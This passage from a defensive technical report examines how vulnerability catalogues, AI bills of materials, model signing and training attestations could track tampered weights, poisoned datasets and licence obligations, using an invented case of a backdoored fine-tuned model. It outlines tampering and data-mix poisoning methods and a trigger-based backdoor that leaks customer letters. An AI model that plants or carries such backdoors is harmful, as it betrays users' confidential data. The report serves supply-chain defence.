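A new entry wouldn't necessarily produce many records either. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists only 19 vulnerabilities that cite CWE-1427, even though prompt injection is probably the best-known attack on language models. The newest is an October 2026 flaw in the development platform GitLab. The count may be low because CNAs usually choose an older entry, such as command injection, or because they follow the CVE AI Working Group's early view that prompt injection alone generally shouldn't get an identifier.

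### Version 5.0

CWE has an AI Working Group to find and fix gaps in its coverage of AI weaknesses, according to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*. MITRE adds AI entries slowly. Version 4.18, released in September 2025, added one, CWE-1434 (MITRE, 2025). In September 2026, MITRE started a special interest group to bring together its earlier work on software, hardware, AI and other fields.

Version 5.0 followed on 28 October 2026. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), it introduced a new data format and added 16 weaknesses, bringing the total to 956 after some deprecations and other changes. The format previously described the stages of making a product in software development terms, such as design and implementation. It can now also name stages specific to AI, and MITRE can link these to how a weakness arises, how to detect it and how to reduce it.

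In a test file that MITRE (2026) prepared for the draft format, one sample entry lists a weakness as arising during "Architecture and Design" and during an AI stage called "Prompting", with a note that the stages might change before release. An entry on unverified training data could similarly record that a developer makes the mistake when collecting data and can detect it before training. Organisations whose tools still use the old format may receive such details only as free-text notes or in a reduced form.

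The new stages provide a place to record information about training, but they don't add a weakness to attach it to. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* still includes the AI view. Its three new views, judging by their identifiers, cover secure coding in Python, in Go and for industrial controllers. One of the 16 new weaknesses, CWE-1461, concerns hardware designs that behave differently in simulation than in the finished circuit. Some of the other 15 might relate to weights or training data, so this assessment of CWE's coverage applies only to version 4.20.

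### Application risks, controls and broad categories

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, also publishes a Top 10 for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition ranks supply chain risks third and "Data and Model Poisoning" fourth. The latter was called "Training Data Poisoning" in the first edition, so OWASP has widened it to include attacks on the model itself.

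The supply-chain entry also warns that dataset licences may restrict how people use, distribute or sell what they build, and it recommends keeping an inventory of the licences involved. Although this is a short passage in one of ten entries, it makes OWASP's list unusual among the security catalogues. The list is for people who build applications, so it can include a legal problem that would not belong in a taxonomy of attacks.

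The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, covers the supply chain in more detail. Its *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) names both attacks in the invented case and notes that attackers can alter weights while the file is in storage or in transit.

CoSAI pays particular attention to tampering inside an organisation. A large model is usually trained in several stages, often by a different team each time, and its weights are stored between stages. If the laboratory set the storage permissions badly, an employee could change the weights before the laboratory published their hash. CoSAI therefore recommends signing the weights at each stage and checking the signature before the next stage begins. This would detect a change made in storage, but not one made by somebody who controls the training.

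CoSAI also notes that an attacker can influence a model by changing the proportions of its training data sources, without adding new data or editing weights. Its example is a mix of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. If an attacker raised the share of forums to 20%, the model would see about four times as many forum posts, including any poisoned ones. Every file would still have the right hash, so CoSAI wants developers to protect these proportions with cryptographic records.

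CoSAI recommends a manifest for the training data that lists the sources' versions, origins and hashes, statistics about their contents, and how they were processed. An investigator could use these details to find out whether the laboratory had trained on a poisoned copy of D. The recommended list doesn't include licences, so the investigator could not tell from the manifest alone that some of the text was for non-commercial use.

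The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader. It collects risks from other frameworks and sorts them by cause and subject. The first edition, in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 frameworks, and later editions have many more. Security is one small part of a scheme that also covers discrimination, misinformation and job losses. Tampering and poisoning would fall under a category for security vulnerabilities and attacks. Licence obligations have no category of their own. The nearest one, on the devaluation of human work, covers harm to creators rather than the obligations of people who use their work. The repository might help a government plan its AI policy, but it would not help the company's engineer.

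### Databases of single cases

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the closest equivalent to CVE among the AI catalogues. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, develops it in the open, and anybody can contribute. Each vulnerability in AVID has an identifier and a short description, and can have several reports, which are concrete examples of the problem.

For their 2026 paper, Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed the public website and counted 40 vulnerabilities, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. They also found ten reports, five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. If each report belongs to a single vulnerability, at least 30 of the 40 had no report on the site. The database is tiny compared with the number of CVE identifiers that GitHub alone has issued this year, so it can't be anywhere near complete for AI.

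AVID's taxonomy is well suited to tampered weights and poisoned datasets. Under security, it has one heading for supply-chain compromise, which includes compromised models, and another for data poisoning. A second set of labels marks the stage of development, from understanding the business problem to deployment. The taxonomy also covers ethics and performance, including bias, misinformation and accuracy, but has no heading for licences.

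One of the 2025 reports, for example, concerns a Hugging Face model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The model rated the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. The entry has a description, a link to the model's page and labels from the taxonomy. It has a 2025 identifier, but someone had already pointed out the bias on Twitter in March 2022.

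An entry like this would be of limited use for recording tampering because it identifies the model by its name on the hub and has no hash. The name may be enough for a bias that the model has always had. But if an attacker replaced B on the laboratory's own page and the laboratory later restored it, the same name would refer to the tampered file on some dates and the original on others.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), maintained by another non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, records harm that has happened or nearly happened. It had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to an MIT tracker cited by Krawczyk and colleagues. It is far larger than AVID, partly because journalists write about accidents and wrongful arrests, but few people write about backdoors that haven't been used.

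An AIID entry gives a title, a description, a date, the system involved, the organisation that allegedly deployed it and the people harmed. If C revealed a customer's letters because of a backdoor, the entry would name the company, the customer and C. None of these basic fields records the file's hash or the model that C came from, so another company that built a product on the same lookalike would have no reason to think the incident concerned it.

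Optional labels can add technical detail. One set, called Goals, Methods and Failures, links an incident to possible causes and lets labellers record how confident they are. This would suit suspected backdoors, since investigators often have to publish before they are certain. However, Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill in the optional labels inconsistently and that most reports have only the basic fields.

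A backdoor that nobody has triggered would not count as an incident under the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, one of the schemes used with AIID. The taxonomy requires a harmed party, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, and an untriggered backdoor involves only the AI system. AIID also allows "issues" for potential harms, which could include the lookalike of B, but an entry would still need more precise fields before the company could match it to a file.

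Licence disputes can get into AIID more easily than into AVID because AIID accepts alleged harms. A photographer's claim that a developer misused their pictures counts as an alleged harm involving an AI system. But the entry would describe only that dispute, so other users of the same dataset could not learn from it whether they were also breaking the licence.

### A precedent from malicious software packages

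Ordinary software had a similar problem with malicious packages. An attacker uploads a package to a public registry under a name that resembles a popular one, or takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a malicious version of the real package. CVE's rules exclude deliberately malicious general-purpose code, and a package that is entirely malware has no coding error to fix.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, started a separate public list of malicious packages in 2023. Its report identifiers begin with MAL instead of CVE. OSV, the database with the PyTorch entries, republishes the reports, which use its machine-readable format. A scanner that already checks OSV for ordinary vulnerabilities can therefore find malicious packages too.

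The format can describe both kinds of attack. A report on a lookalike package can list every version as affected, because no good version exists, while a report on a hijacked package can list only the bad versions. Neither report needs a fix in the usual sense, since the remedy is to remove the package and deal with whatever it did. These cases correspond closely to the two versions of the attack on B, a lookalike and a hijacked account.

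This is good evidence that a useful list doesn't have to be part of CVE or wait for changes to CVE's rules. But OpenSSF can confirm its entries more easily than a model list could, because an analyst can read a suspicious package, or run it in isolation and watch it steal a password. The trigger and the intent are usually much harder to establish in a weights file. A model list that accepted weaker evidence would risk accusing honest developers whose models merely behave oddly.

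The precedent is less helpful for poisoned data. B would be a harmful model from an honest laboratory, so a label that means "malicious" would be unfair to the laboratory even if it correctly warned users. The precedent does not help with licences, because D contains nothing that a user needs to remove for security reasons.

### Coverage of the three risks

In the table below, "type" means that a catalogue names the kind of risk, and "instances" means that it lists single cases.

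| Catalogue | What it lists | Weight tampering | Data poisoning at source | Licence obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Types of attack | Type | Type | Omitted |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques and case studies | Type and a few instances | Type and a few instances | Omitted |
| CWE 4.20 | Types of weakness | No AI entry; general entries come close | No AI entry; a general entry fits some cases | Omitted |
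| OWASP Top 10 | Ranked application risks | Type | Type | Type, briefly |
| CoSAI | Supply-chain risks and controls | Type | Type | Not in its recommended data manifest |
| AVID | Single vulnerabilities | Type, with room for instances | Type, with room for instances | Omitted |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents | Instances, if somebody alleges harm | Instances, if somebody alleges harm | Instances, if somebody alleges harm |
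| MIT AI Risk Repository | Broad categories of risk | Part of a security category | Part of a security category | No category of its own |
| OpenSSF malicious packages | Malicious software packages | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

Most of these catalogues recognise tampering and poisoning as types of risk. For individual cases, ATLAS has a few narratives, AVID has a small database, and AIID has a large database organised around harms. None of them appears to list individual tampered weight files with hashes that the company's scanner could check.

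Of the three risks, the catalogues cover licence obligations least. Only OWASP names them as a type of risk, and it does so in passing. This is partly because most of the catalogues come from security specialists, and a licence condition is not a security problem. The lists were never meant to measure legal risk, so their sparse coverage of it does not show that the risk is small.

However, the licence audits by the Data Provenance Initiative and LG together cover thousands of individual datasets. No public list of poisoned datasets or tampered models is nearly as large. The audits record licence terms but don't record whether anyone has violated them.

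## Inventories, signatures and attestations

Suppose somebody publishes a good catalogue entry for the poisoned text in dataset D, listing the hash of every bad copy and the dates when people could download it. If the laboratory never disclosed that it had trained B on D, the company could read the entry without knowing that it concerned model C.

A catalogue lists bad items, an inventory lists the items an organisation has, and a signature lets the organisation check that a file is the one named on its label. The company needs both the catalogue and the inventory to find out whether it has any of the bad items. Without signatures, the inventory may list the laboratory's B when the file on the server is the lookalike.

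*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a database of AI vulnerabilities that relies on AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) to describe the affected models. Its sample entry covers an attack that determines whether a given record was in a model's training data. The entry lists the data source as MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, and the model's version as "2017". Many models have been trained on MNIST, and the entry has no hash to identify the affected ones. The paper acknowledges that matching a vulnerability to particular products may need further research.

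### Two formats for the inventory

Most software inventories use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, and both now cover models and datasets. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), a Linux Foundation project, began as a way to record the licences of software packages, so developers have long tracked licences separately from vulnerabilities. Companies look for licence problems in the inventory and don't expect them to have CVE numbers. They could check dataset licences the same way.

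Version 3.0.1 of the SPDX specification (2024) covers AI models and datasets. It has nine profiles, which are sets of fields and rules for particular subjects. According to the SPDX group that maintains them, the AI profile covers a model's architecture, training and performance, and the Dataset profile covers a dataset's sources, processing and usage restrictions. Only the Core profile is mandatory, so an inventory can follow the standard without using either of these.

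SPDX's *AI* page defines the AI profile and sets two conditions for following it: every AI package must have exactly one declared licence and exactly one concluded licence. The declared licence is the one the supplier states, and the concluded licence is the one the inventory's author believes applies. These fields could record the difference between the UltraFeedback dataset's MIT label and its stricter underlying terms. However, an author who hasn't investigated can enter "no assertion", which satisfies the rule without giving any information.

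CycloneDX comes from OWASP, and the standards body Ecma adopted version 1.7 in December 2025. Ecma's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires a file to state its format and version. Each component needs only a type and a name. According to the SBoM software library's documentation, CycloneDX recommends but doesn't require that every model have a model card, which is a summary of the model's training, uses and limits.

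| Information | Where SPDX 3.0.1 puts it | Where CycloneDX 1.7 puts it | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Identifier, name, version, supplier | Type, name, version, publisher | Basic details in both |
| Hash | `verifiedUsing` | `hashes` | No |
| Parent model | A `descendantOf` link | `pedigree.ancestors` | No |
| Training data | A `trainedOn` link | `datasets`, in the model card | No |
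| Data origin | `originatedBy`, `dataCollectionProcess` | Publisher and web address of the dataset | Optional in CycloneDX |
| Licence | Declared and concluded licence | `licenses` | In SPDX's AI profile only |

A valid inventory can still be useless for finding a bad component. The official sample record for a text-to-speech model in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* names the parent model and links to the training data, but has no hash or licence for any of them. The dataset's version is "SNAPSHOT", so a reader could not tell a copy made before a poisoning attack from one made after it.

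A more useful record for C might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "C",
      "version": "1.0",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e..." }],
      "pedigree": { "ancestors": [{
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "publisher": "The laboratory",
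        "name": "B",
        "version": "2.0",
        "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e09a..." }],
        "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "dataset-D" }] } }
      }] },
      "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
        "datasets": [{ "ref": "customer-letters" }] } }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "dataset-D",
      "type": "data",
      "publisher": "The research group",
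      "name": "D",
      "version": "2026-02-10",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b35d..." }],
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "CC-BY-4.0" } }]
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "customer-letters",
      "type": "data",
      "name": "Customer correspondence"
    }
  ]
}
```

If a catalogue listed the lookalike's hash, a scanner could compare it with the hash recorded here for B. An entry for copies of D from before 1 March would match the version date. The licence field is less helpful because it gives the research group's own label, CC BY, which allows commercial use. A reader could not tell from it that some of the text in D came with a non-commercial condition.

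### Signing a model

OpenSSF, the group behind the list of malicious packages, also has a model-signing project. Its tool hashes every file in the model's folder, since developers often split a large model's weights across many files. It then lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, which the laboratory signs.

The laboratory can sign with a key that it keeps for years, or it can use Sigstore, a free signing service. To use Sigstore, an employee or an automated system logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a temporary key to that identity. The signing tool signs the manifest and discards the key, and Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The laboratory has no long-term key to lose, and it can watch the log for signatures that somebody else makes in its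 name.

The company's software checks the download in the following order:

1. It hashes the files again and compares them with the manifest, looking for any that are altered, missing or extra.
2. It checks that the signature matches the manifest and that the certificate was valid when the log recorded the signature.
3. It checks that the identity on the certificate is the one the company expects for the laboratory.

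The identity check is the easiest to get wrong. Whoever uploaded the lookalike of B can sign it under their own identity, and a tool that checks only whether the signature is valid would accept it.

A valid signature, like a matching hash, can't reveal a backdoor that was in B before the laboratory signed it. Guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025) warns that hashes and signatures also don't detect changes made to data before publication.

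### A signed account of the training

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), another OpenSSF project, covers how a file was made. When a build service turns source code into a finished program, it produces a statement called a provenance attestation. The statement contains the hash of the finished file, the build settings, the inputs and their hashes, and the identity of the service. From SLSA's second level upwards, the service itself signs the statement, so a developer can't simply write a false one by hand.

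Training can count as a build. For B, the finished file would be the weights, and the inputs would be the training code, the settings and the laboratory's copy of D. For C, the inputs would be B and the customer letters. A verifier checks that a trusted service signed each statement and that the hash listed for the finished file matches the file at hand. It then compares the listed inputs with the expected ones. If the statements for B and C give the same hash for B, that is good evidence for the link between them in the lineage graph. The verifier can check the link between B and D in the same way.

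This would help most with a poisoned dataset. The laboratory could not tell from the attestation that D was bad, but once somebody discovered the poison, the hash would show whether B had trained on an affected copy. However, SLSA doesn't require a complete list of inputs, so D's absence from the list would be weaker evidence than its presence.

Software developers can sometimes check a build by repeating it. ASD's ACSC recommends that model developers release the components and instructions so that users can build the model themselves and compare checksums. This is realistic for small models. For a large one, the user would have to pay for the training run again, and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order and produce slightly different weights. A user who can't repeat the training has to trust the service that signed the statement, and an intruder who controls that service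 can sign false statements.

| Measure | Weight tampering | Data poisoning at source | Licence obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Reveals a bad copy once a catalogue lists its hash | Reveals which models used a bad dataset, if their developers declared it | Reveals the declared terms |
| Model signature | Prevents use of a lookalike or swapped file, if the user checks the signer; leaves earlier tampering untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
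| Training attestation | Reveals a swapped input or a later edit, unless the attacker controls the training service | Reveals which copy of the data the developer used, but not whether it is poisoned | Reveals which datasets to check, but not their terms |

### How complete the records are

Figures for finished AIBOMs are hard to find, so the best evidence comes from the hub pages that automatic tools would draw on. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data. At that rate, software could match an alert about a dataset to at most about one model in 14. Most models don't name a parent model either. A tool that builds an AIBOM from a hub page can't add facts that the page lacks, and a well-formatted file may make the gaps less obvious.

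Companies may keep better records privately. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) report that more than one major contractor claims to use AIBOMs internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements. They think practical use is at an early stage overall. Friedman previously led the US government's work on software inventories, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

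### What governments recommend

ASD's ACSC gives the most direct advice. It says organisations should require and maintain an AIBOM and an SBOM, or equivalent documents, for their AI systems, and keep a register of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. Seven agencies from other countries co-released the guidance.

The G7 countries took longer to agree on what an AIBOM should contain. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Germany's information security office (BSI), set out the concept. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed with about 50 "minimum elements" in seven groups. The model and dataset groups both include a name, an identifier, a hash and a licence. The dataset group also includes provenance, meaning where the data came from and how it was collected and processed.

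Two details of the list would cause trouble in the invented case. First, parent models have no separate element. They belong in the general description of the model, with its capabilities and limitations, where they would be harder for software to extract. Second, the dataset group has no version or date, although the model group has both. If the laboratory supplied no hash for D, the company might not be able to tell whether B had used a copy from before or after 1 March.

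The elements aren't mandatory. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also says an inventory isn't sufficient alone and organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Connecting it to advisories helps only if they cover models and datasets, which they mostly don't at present.

CISA and its partners published their general SBOM guidance two months later. It refers readers to the G7 list for AI and adds no AI elements of its own. Unlike the 2021 edition, it includes a hash and a licence for each component. But it defines the hash in terms of an "executable" file and allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code. A supplier could reasonably read this as permission to omit weights and datasets.

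That omission would undermine one of the main uses of an SBOM. According to CISA, recipients should be able to rule out a new vulnerability if the SBOM doesn't list the affected component. If the company's supplier had left out all the weights and datasets, the company could wrongly conclude that it was safe from every problem in B and D.

### Objections and replies

Friedman and Leiserson concede that the origin and lineage of training data, which often matter for security, will frequently be missing for the most widely used models because many of the largest developers treat them as trade secrets. They still want inventories to include a field for this information, with any gap recorded as a "known unknown". CISA also asks suppliers to state whether they don't know a fact or are withholding it. If the laboratory says it is withholding its list of datasets, the company at least knows to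 ask it when news about dataset D breaks.

Developers can also disclose only part of this information. Ecma's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) lets a developer put its account of how it trained a model in a separate file with tighter access controls. A customer could also ask a specific question instead of demanding the whole list. A US law passed in 2022, whose prohibitions take effect in December 2027, will require government contractors to certify that they don't use certain hardware from three Chinese companies. Friedman and Leiserson suggest similar certificates for data. A laboratory could certify that it had never trained on an affected copy of D, and it wouldn't have to name any other dataset. These are reasonable compromises, but they depend on the laboratory answering promptly and truthfully.

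*Datasets are too large to list or hash.* Size itself is a smaller problem than it sounds. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 300 terabytes would take about three and a half days on one processor, or under an hour on 100. The developer also doesn't have to publish a hash for every item. It can hash the items, then hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until only one is left. For five billion items this takes

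$$\lceil \log_2 (5 \times 10^9) \rceil = 33$$

rounds. The final hash is 32 bytes long and would change if any item changed. To prove that one page was in the dataset, the laboratory would need to reveal only the page and 33 other hashes, about one kilobyte in total. This also helps with secrecy, since the other pages stay private.

Datasets that keep changing, such as a shared folder of documents, are harder cases. For these, Friedman and Leiserson suggest a dated release identifier or another integrity check. A hash also matches only exact copies. If the laboratory's cleaning software removed a menu from a poisoned page, the hash would change but the poison might remain.

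The most serious objection is that developers fill in the fields themselves and nobody checks them, and standards bodies largely accept it. Ecma notes that CycloneDX doesn't define a way to verify that an inventory is accurate or complete. The signature on an SBOM proves who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are correct.

Outsiders can easily test some fields. Anyone with the weights can check the hash, and a claim about the parent model can often be confirmed or contradicted by comparing weights, as Bin Adil and Aamir do. A licence audit can catch a wrong label. CycloneDX can record who supplied each fact and what evidence supports it, so a reader can trust a laboratory's attestation more than a volunteer's guess. Friedman and Leiserson add that contract law and penalties for false claims can deter dishonest suppliers, and that outside assessors could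 certify the records.

The list of training datasets is much harder to check, because nobody can establish by examining B that the laboratory trained it on D and nothing else. An outside auditor would need access to the training records. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends provenance records for validation and fine-tuning data as well as the main training data, partly to make such audits possible.

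Friedman and Leiserson partly agree that it is too early to require AIBOMs. They consider some G7 elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently, and warn that customers with incompatible demands would raise costs and turn industry against the idea. They propose first requiring suppliers only to know what is in their products and be able to answer questions about it. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of software components without prescribing its format. Meanwhile, a working group would agree on a short list of fields, and governments would set a timetable for making them compulsory.

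This order seems sensible, but the simpler duty would leave the records with the supplier. The company would have to contact the laboratory each time it read about a bad dataset, and the laboratory would have to answer every customer separately.

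## What a record would have to contain

A public record of the poisoned text in dataset D would save the laboratory from answering every customer separately, but only if customers could act on it without asking more questions. Researchers and companies have published several proposals for such records. Most concentrate on models that misbehave, and none treats a licence obligation as a reason for an entry.

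### Published proposals

The AI vulnerability database that Fazelnia and colleagues propose would work much like the NVD. Each entry would have 15 fields, and organisations similar to CNAs would assign the identifiers. Many of the fields, such as the description, references, supplier and affected products, are familiar from software. Others cover model details, the root cause and the current status, for example "patched".

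The proposal also includes a separate list of AI weaknesses in four classes: poor validation of samples, poor filtering of data, learning algorithms that crafted inputs can corrupt, and poor privacy safeguards. The poisoned text in D would fit the first class well. The lookalike of model B fits none of them, because the company's mistake was to accept weights from an unknown publisher.

The proposal usefully gives each remedy its own entry, including its limits, so an engineer could learn when not to rely on it. The sample remedy detects poisoned training examples by measuring how far they are from trusted ones. According to its entry, this method doesn't work against label flipping, an attack that changes the labels on examples.

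*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw differently, as any unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits that a model's developer states in an extended model card. A user who finds a flaw sends the developer the inputs and the unwanted outputs. The developer checks whether these samples support the report and whether the behaviour violates the card. If the developer rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the developer's confidential data. The system keeps the samples from accepted reports and reruns them later, since a new version of a model can reintroduce an old problem.

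This would settle some cases that are unclear under CVE's rules. A backdoor that makes model C recommend a certain brand of printer may violate no security policy, but it is plainly outside C's purpose. The weakness is that developers write their own model cards. Cattell and colleagues note that the card for one of Mistral's base models is too sparse for their process, and that releasing a model only as a base for other systems puts many flaws out of scope. They would therefore include any sufficiently common use, even if the card doesn't mention it.

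The procedure also depends on the developer being honest. A report on the lookalike of B would go first to the attacker who published the lookalike. Dataset D has no behaviour to compare with a card until somebody trains a model on it, and a licence condition has none at all. The proposal acknowledges that developers lack established tools for tracking datasets that change.

Krawczyk and colleagues approach the problem from threat intelligence, where analysts share "indicators of compromise", meaning evidence that a system or file may be malicious. They reproduce a table of malicious model files from Hugging Face that lists each file's repository, type and SHA-1 hash. The files come from investigations of software supply-chain attacks, but the same layout would also suit tampered weights, preferably with SHA-256 in place of SHA-1, because researchers have produced different files with the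 same SHA-1 hash.

They also suggest similarity hashes, which change only slightly when a file does, so a scanner could recognise a modified copy of a known bad file. This would be risky for fine-tuned models because the lookalike of B may differ very little from the laboratory's B. A search for one would probably find the other, so a match would be a reason to test a model but not evidence against it.

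Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, argues that CVE has concentrated on vulnerabilities and left out harmful artefacts such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. This is too strong as a description of CVE's rules, which let a CNA list a product that somebody has modified to make it malicious. The company also argues that building on existing systems is the fastest way to get new standards accepted, which is plausible because organisations already have tools that read CVE records. It doesn't specify what fields a record should have.

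### Two American initiatives

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center for critical infrastructure operators to share threat information. According to Palo Alto Networks, the plan also encourages organisations to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. In January 2026 the company still described the centre as yet to be established.

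The second initiative is further along. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directed the Treasury and CISA to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. An official said it would stop organisations from wasting effort on the same flaws, and that engineers from industry and government would decide which to fix first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

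Despite its name, the clearinghouse is mainly for flaws that AI finds in software, not for flaws in AI models. Its software checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements then become cases in VINCE, which CISA uses to coordinate disclosure with suppliers. This process would work well if an AI tool found another mistake in PyTorch's loader, but for the poisoned text in D there would be no obvious supplier to receive the report and no patch to distribute.

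*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises about the clearinghouse overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. The clearinghouse's methods for validating reports and removing duplicates could be useful to a catalogue of AI components. Neither initiative supplies the fields such a catalogue would need.

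### The fields

The table below lists eight fields. The last column shows what comes from the proposals and what this report adds because of problems in the invented case.

| Field | Common to all three risks | Particular to one risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact artefact | Name, publisher, version and hash | Download dates for a dataset; the affected part of the data for a licence | Model details from Fazelnia; hashes from Krawczyk; the rest inferred |
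| Kind of risk | One of the three | Type of attack, or type of licence condition | Weakness type from Fazelnia; the licence category inferred |
| Origin | How the problem arose, and between which dates | The parent file for tampering; the source pages for poisoning; the licence text for a licence | Root cause from Fazelnia; the dates inferred |
| Evidence | What somebody observed, and how to check it | Trigger tests for a model; copies of the source for data and licences | Samples and outputs from Cattell; grades of strength inferred |
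| Descendants | Known derived models, each with a status | For a licence, a status for each use and country | Affected products from Fazelnia; the statuses inferred |
| Conditions of harm | What has to happen before anyone suffers | The trigger for a backdoor; intended use and jurisdiction for a licence | Exploitability from Fazelnia; purpose and limits from Cattell; jurisdiction inferred |
| Remedy | What a user should do now | Replacement, retraining or a new licence | Mitigation from Fazelnia; the licence remedies inferred |
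| Dispute and withdrawal | Who objected, the decision and the reasons | The people entitled to object | Appeals from Cattell; the withdrawal history inferred |

Fazelnia's proposal records a model's licence and intended use in its AI bill of materials, not in the vulnerability entry. This makes sense for ordinary vulnerabilities, but a catalogue entry for a licence obligation needs to include the licence and intended use, because whether there is a problem depends on the user.

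The evidence field needs separate grades for whether the altered material is present, whether it has the claimed effect, and how it got there. An investigator may be certain that somebody planted text in a dataset but have no idea whether it affects any model, and a single rating of "medium confidence" would hide this. For a licence, the grades would cover whether the condition exists, whether it applies to the use in question, and where the text came from.

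The descendants field would use the four statuses from the lineage search: affected, possibly affected, not affected and unknown. Every status should have a date and a reason, so that if the laboratory later disclosed when it downloaded D, the catalogue's maintainers could update the statuses of B and everything below it without reinvestigating the whole case.

### Three records for the invented case

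In the following records, the company has fine-tuned C from the altered copy of B and distilled it into a smaller model, E. The hashes are shortened, and the identifiers and test results are invented.

| Field | EX-1: C's weights | EX-2: poisoned text in D | EX-3: non-commercial text in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact artefact | C, version 1.0, SHA-256 `7c1e...` | D, version 2026-02-10, SHA-256 `b35d...`, and other copies from before 1 March 2026 | The 2% of D that came from one website; same version and hash as EX-2 |
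| Kind of risk | Weight tampering, inherited from a parent | Data poisoning at source | Licence obligation: no commercial use |
| Origin | The company fine-tuned C from an altered copy of B, SHA-256 `e09a...`, which an unknown account had published | Somebody edited web pages shortly before the research group copied them | The website's owner used a CC BY-NC licence; the research group labelled all of D as CC BY |
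| Evidence | The trigger worked on 20 of 100 prompts with C and on 0 of 300 with the laboratory's B; a second tester confirmed this | Page histories show the edits, and the text is in D; nobody has shown an effect in a trained model | A dated copy of the website's licence page; whether the condition applies to models is unsettled |
| Descendants | E: possibly affected | B, C and E: unknown, because the laboratory hasn't said when it downloaded D | B and E: possibly affected for commercial use; C: not affected, because the company bought a licence |
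| Conditions of harm | A message contains the trigger, and C reveals another customer's letters | A developer trains on an affected copy, and the text survives filtering | Commercial use in a country where the condition extends to the weights |
| Remedy | Withdraw C and fine-tune again from the laboratory's B; test E | Replace the copy of D; test models trained on it, and retrain any that show the behaviour | Buy a licence, stop commercial use, or remove the text and retrain |
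| Who may dispute it | The company; the laboratory, for statements about B | The research group, the website owners and the laboratory | The text's owner, the research group and anyone who uses D |

EX-1 would be useful to the company's customers but to few others, since C is a private model. A fourth record, for the altered copy of B, would matter most to the public. EX-1 should link to it, so that another company with the same file could find the warning by the file's hash.

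EX-2 gives an engineer less information than a typical CVE record does. But even before anyone knows whether the planted text does any harm, an engineer who reads the record can check the date of any copy of D, ask the laboratory about its own copy, and avoid training on the old version.

The entry for C in EX-3 depends on a private contract. The company may not want to publish the terms, and a public catalogue couldn't verify them without seeing the contract. A public version of EX-3 would probably list C as possibly affected or omit it, and the company would record C as "not affected" in its own inventory.

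### Why a CVSS score doesn't transfer

CVSS works for the PyTorch loader because analysts can answer its questions about the flaw with reasonable confidence. Its questions are much harder to answer for a backdoor. Suppose that the altered copy of B reveals confidential letters when a message contains the trigger, and does nothing else harmful. Under version 3.1 of the scoring rules, the base score is

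$$6.42 \times 0.56 + 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \times a \times u$$

rounded up to one decimal place. The 0.56 represents a serious loss of confidentiality. The two values of 0.85 represent an attack over a network and an attacker who needs no account. The analyst sets $a$ to 0.77 if the attack is easy and 0.44 if it is complex, and $u$ to 0.85 if it works without anyone's help and 0.62 if a user has to do something.

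The attack is easy for the person who chose the trigger but almost impossible for anyone else. Somebody at the company had to download the file, which arguably counts as user involvement, but after that the attacker needs no help. Depending on how the analyst judges these two points, the score is 7.5 ("high") or 6.5, 5.9 or 5.3 (all "medium"). The formula also doesn't include the success rate, so a backdoor that works one time in five gets the same score as one that always works.

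To score the poisoned text in D, the analyst would have to score its effect on a model that may not exist. The licence condition causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the rules give it a score of 0.0. A manager who sorted problems by score would find the licence at the bottom, even if it could force the company to withdraw its product.

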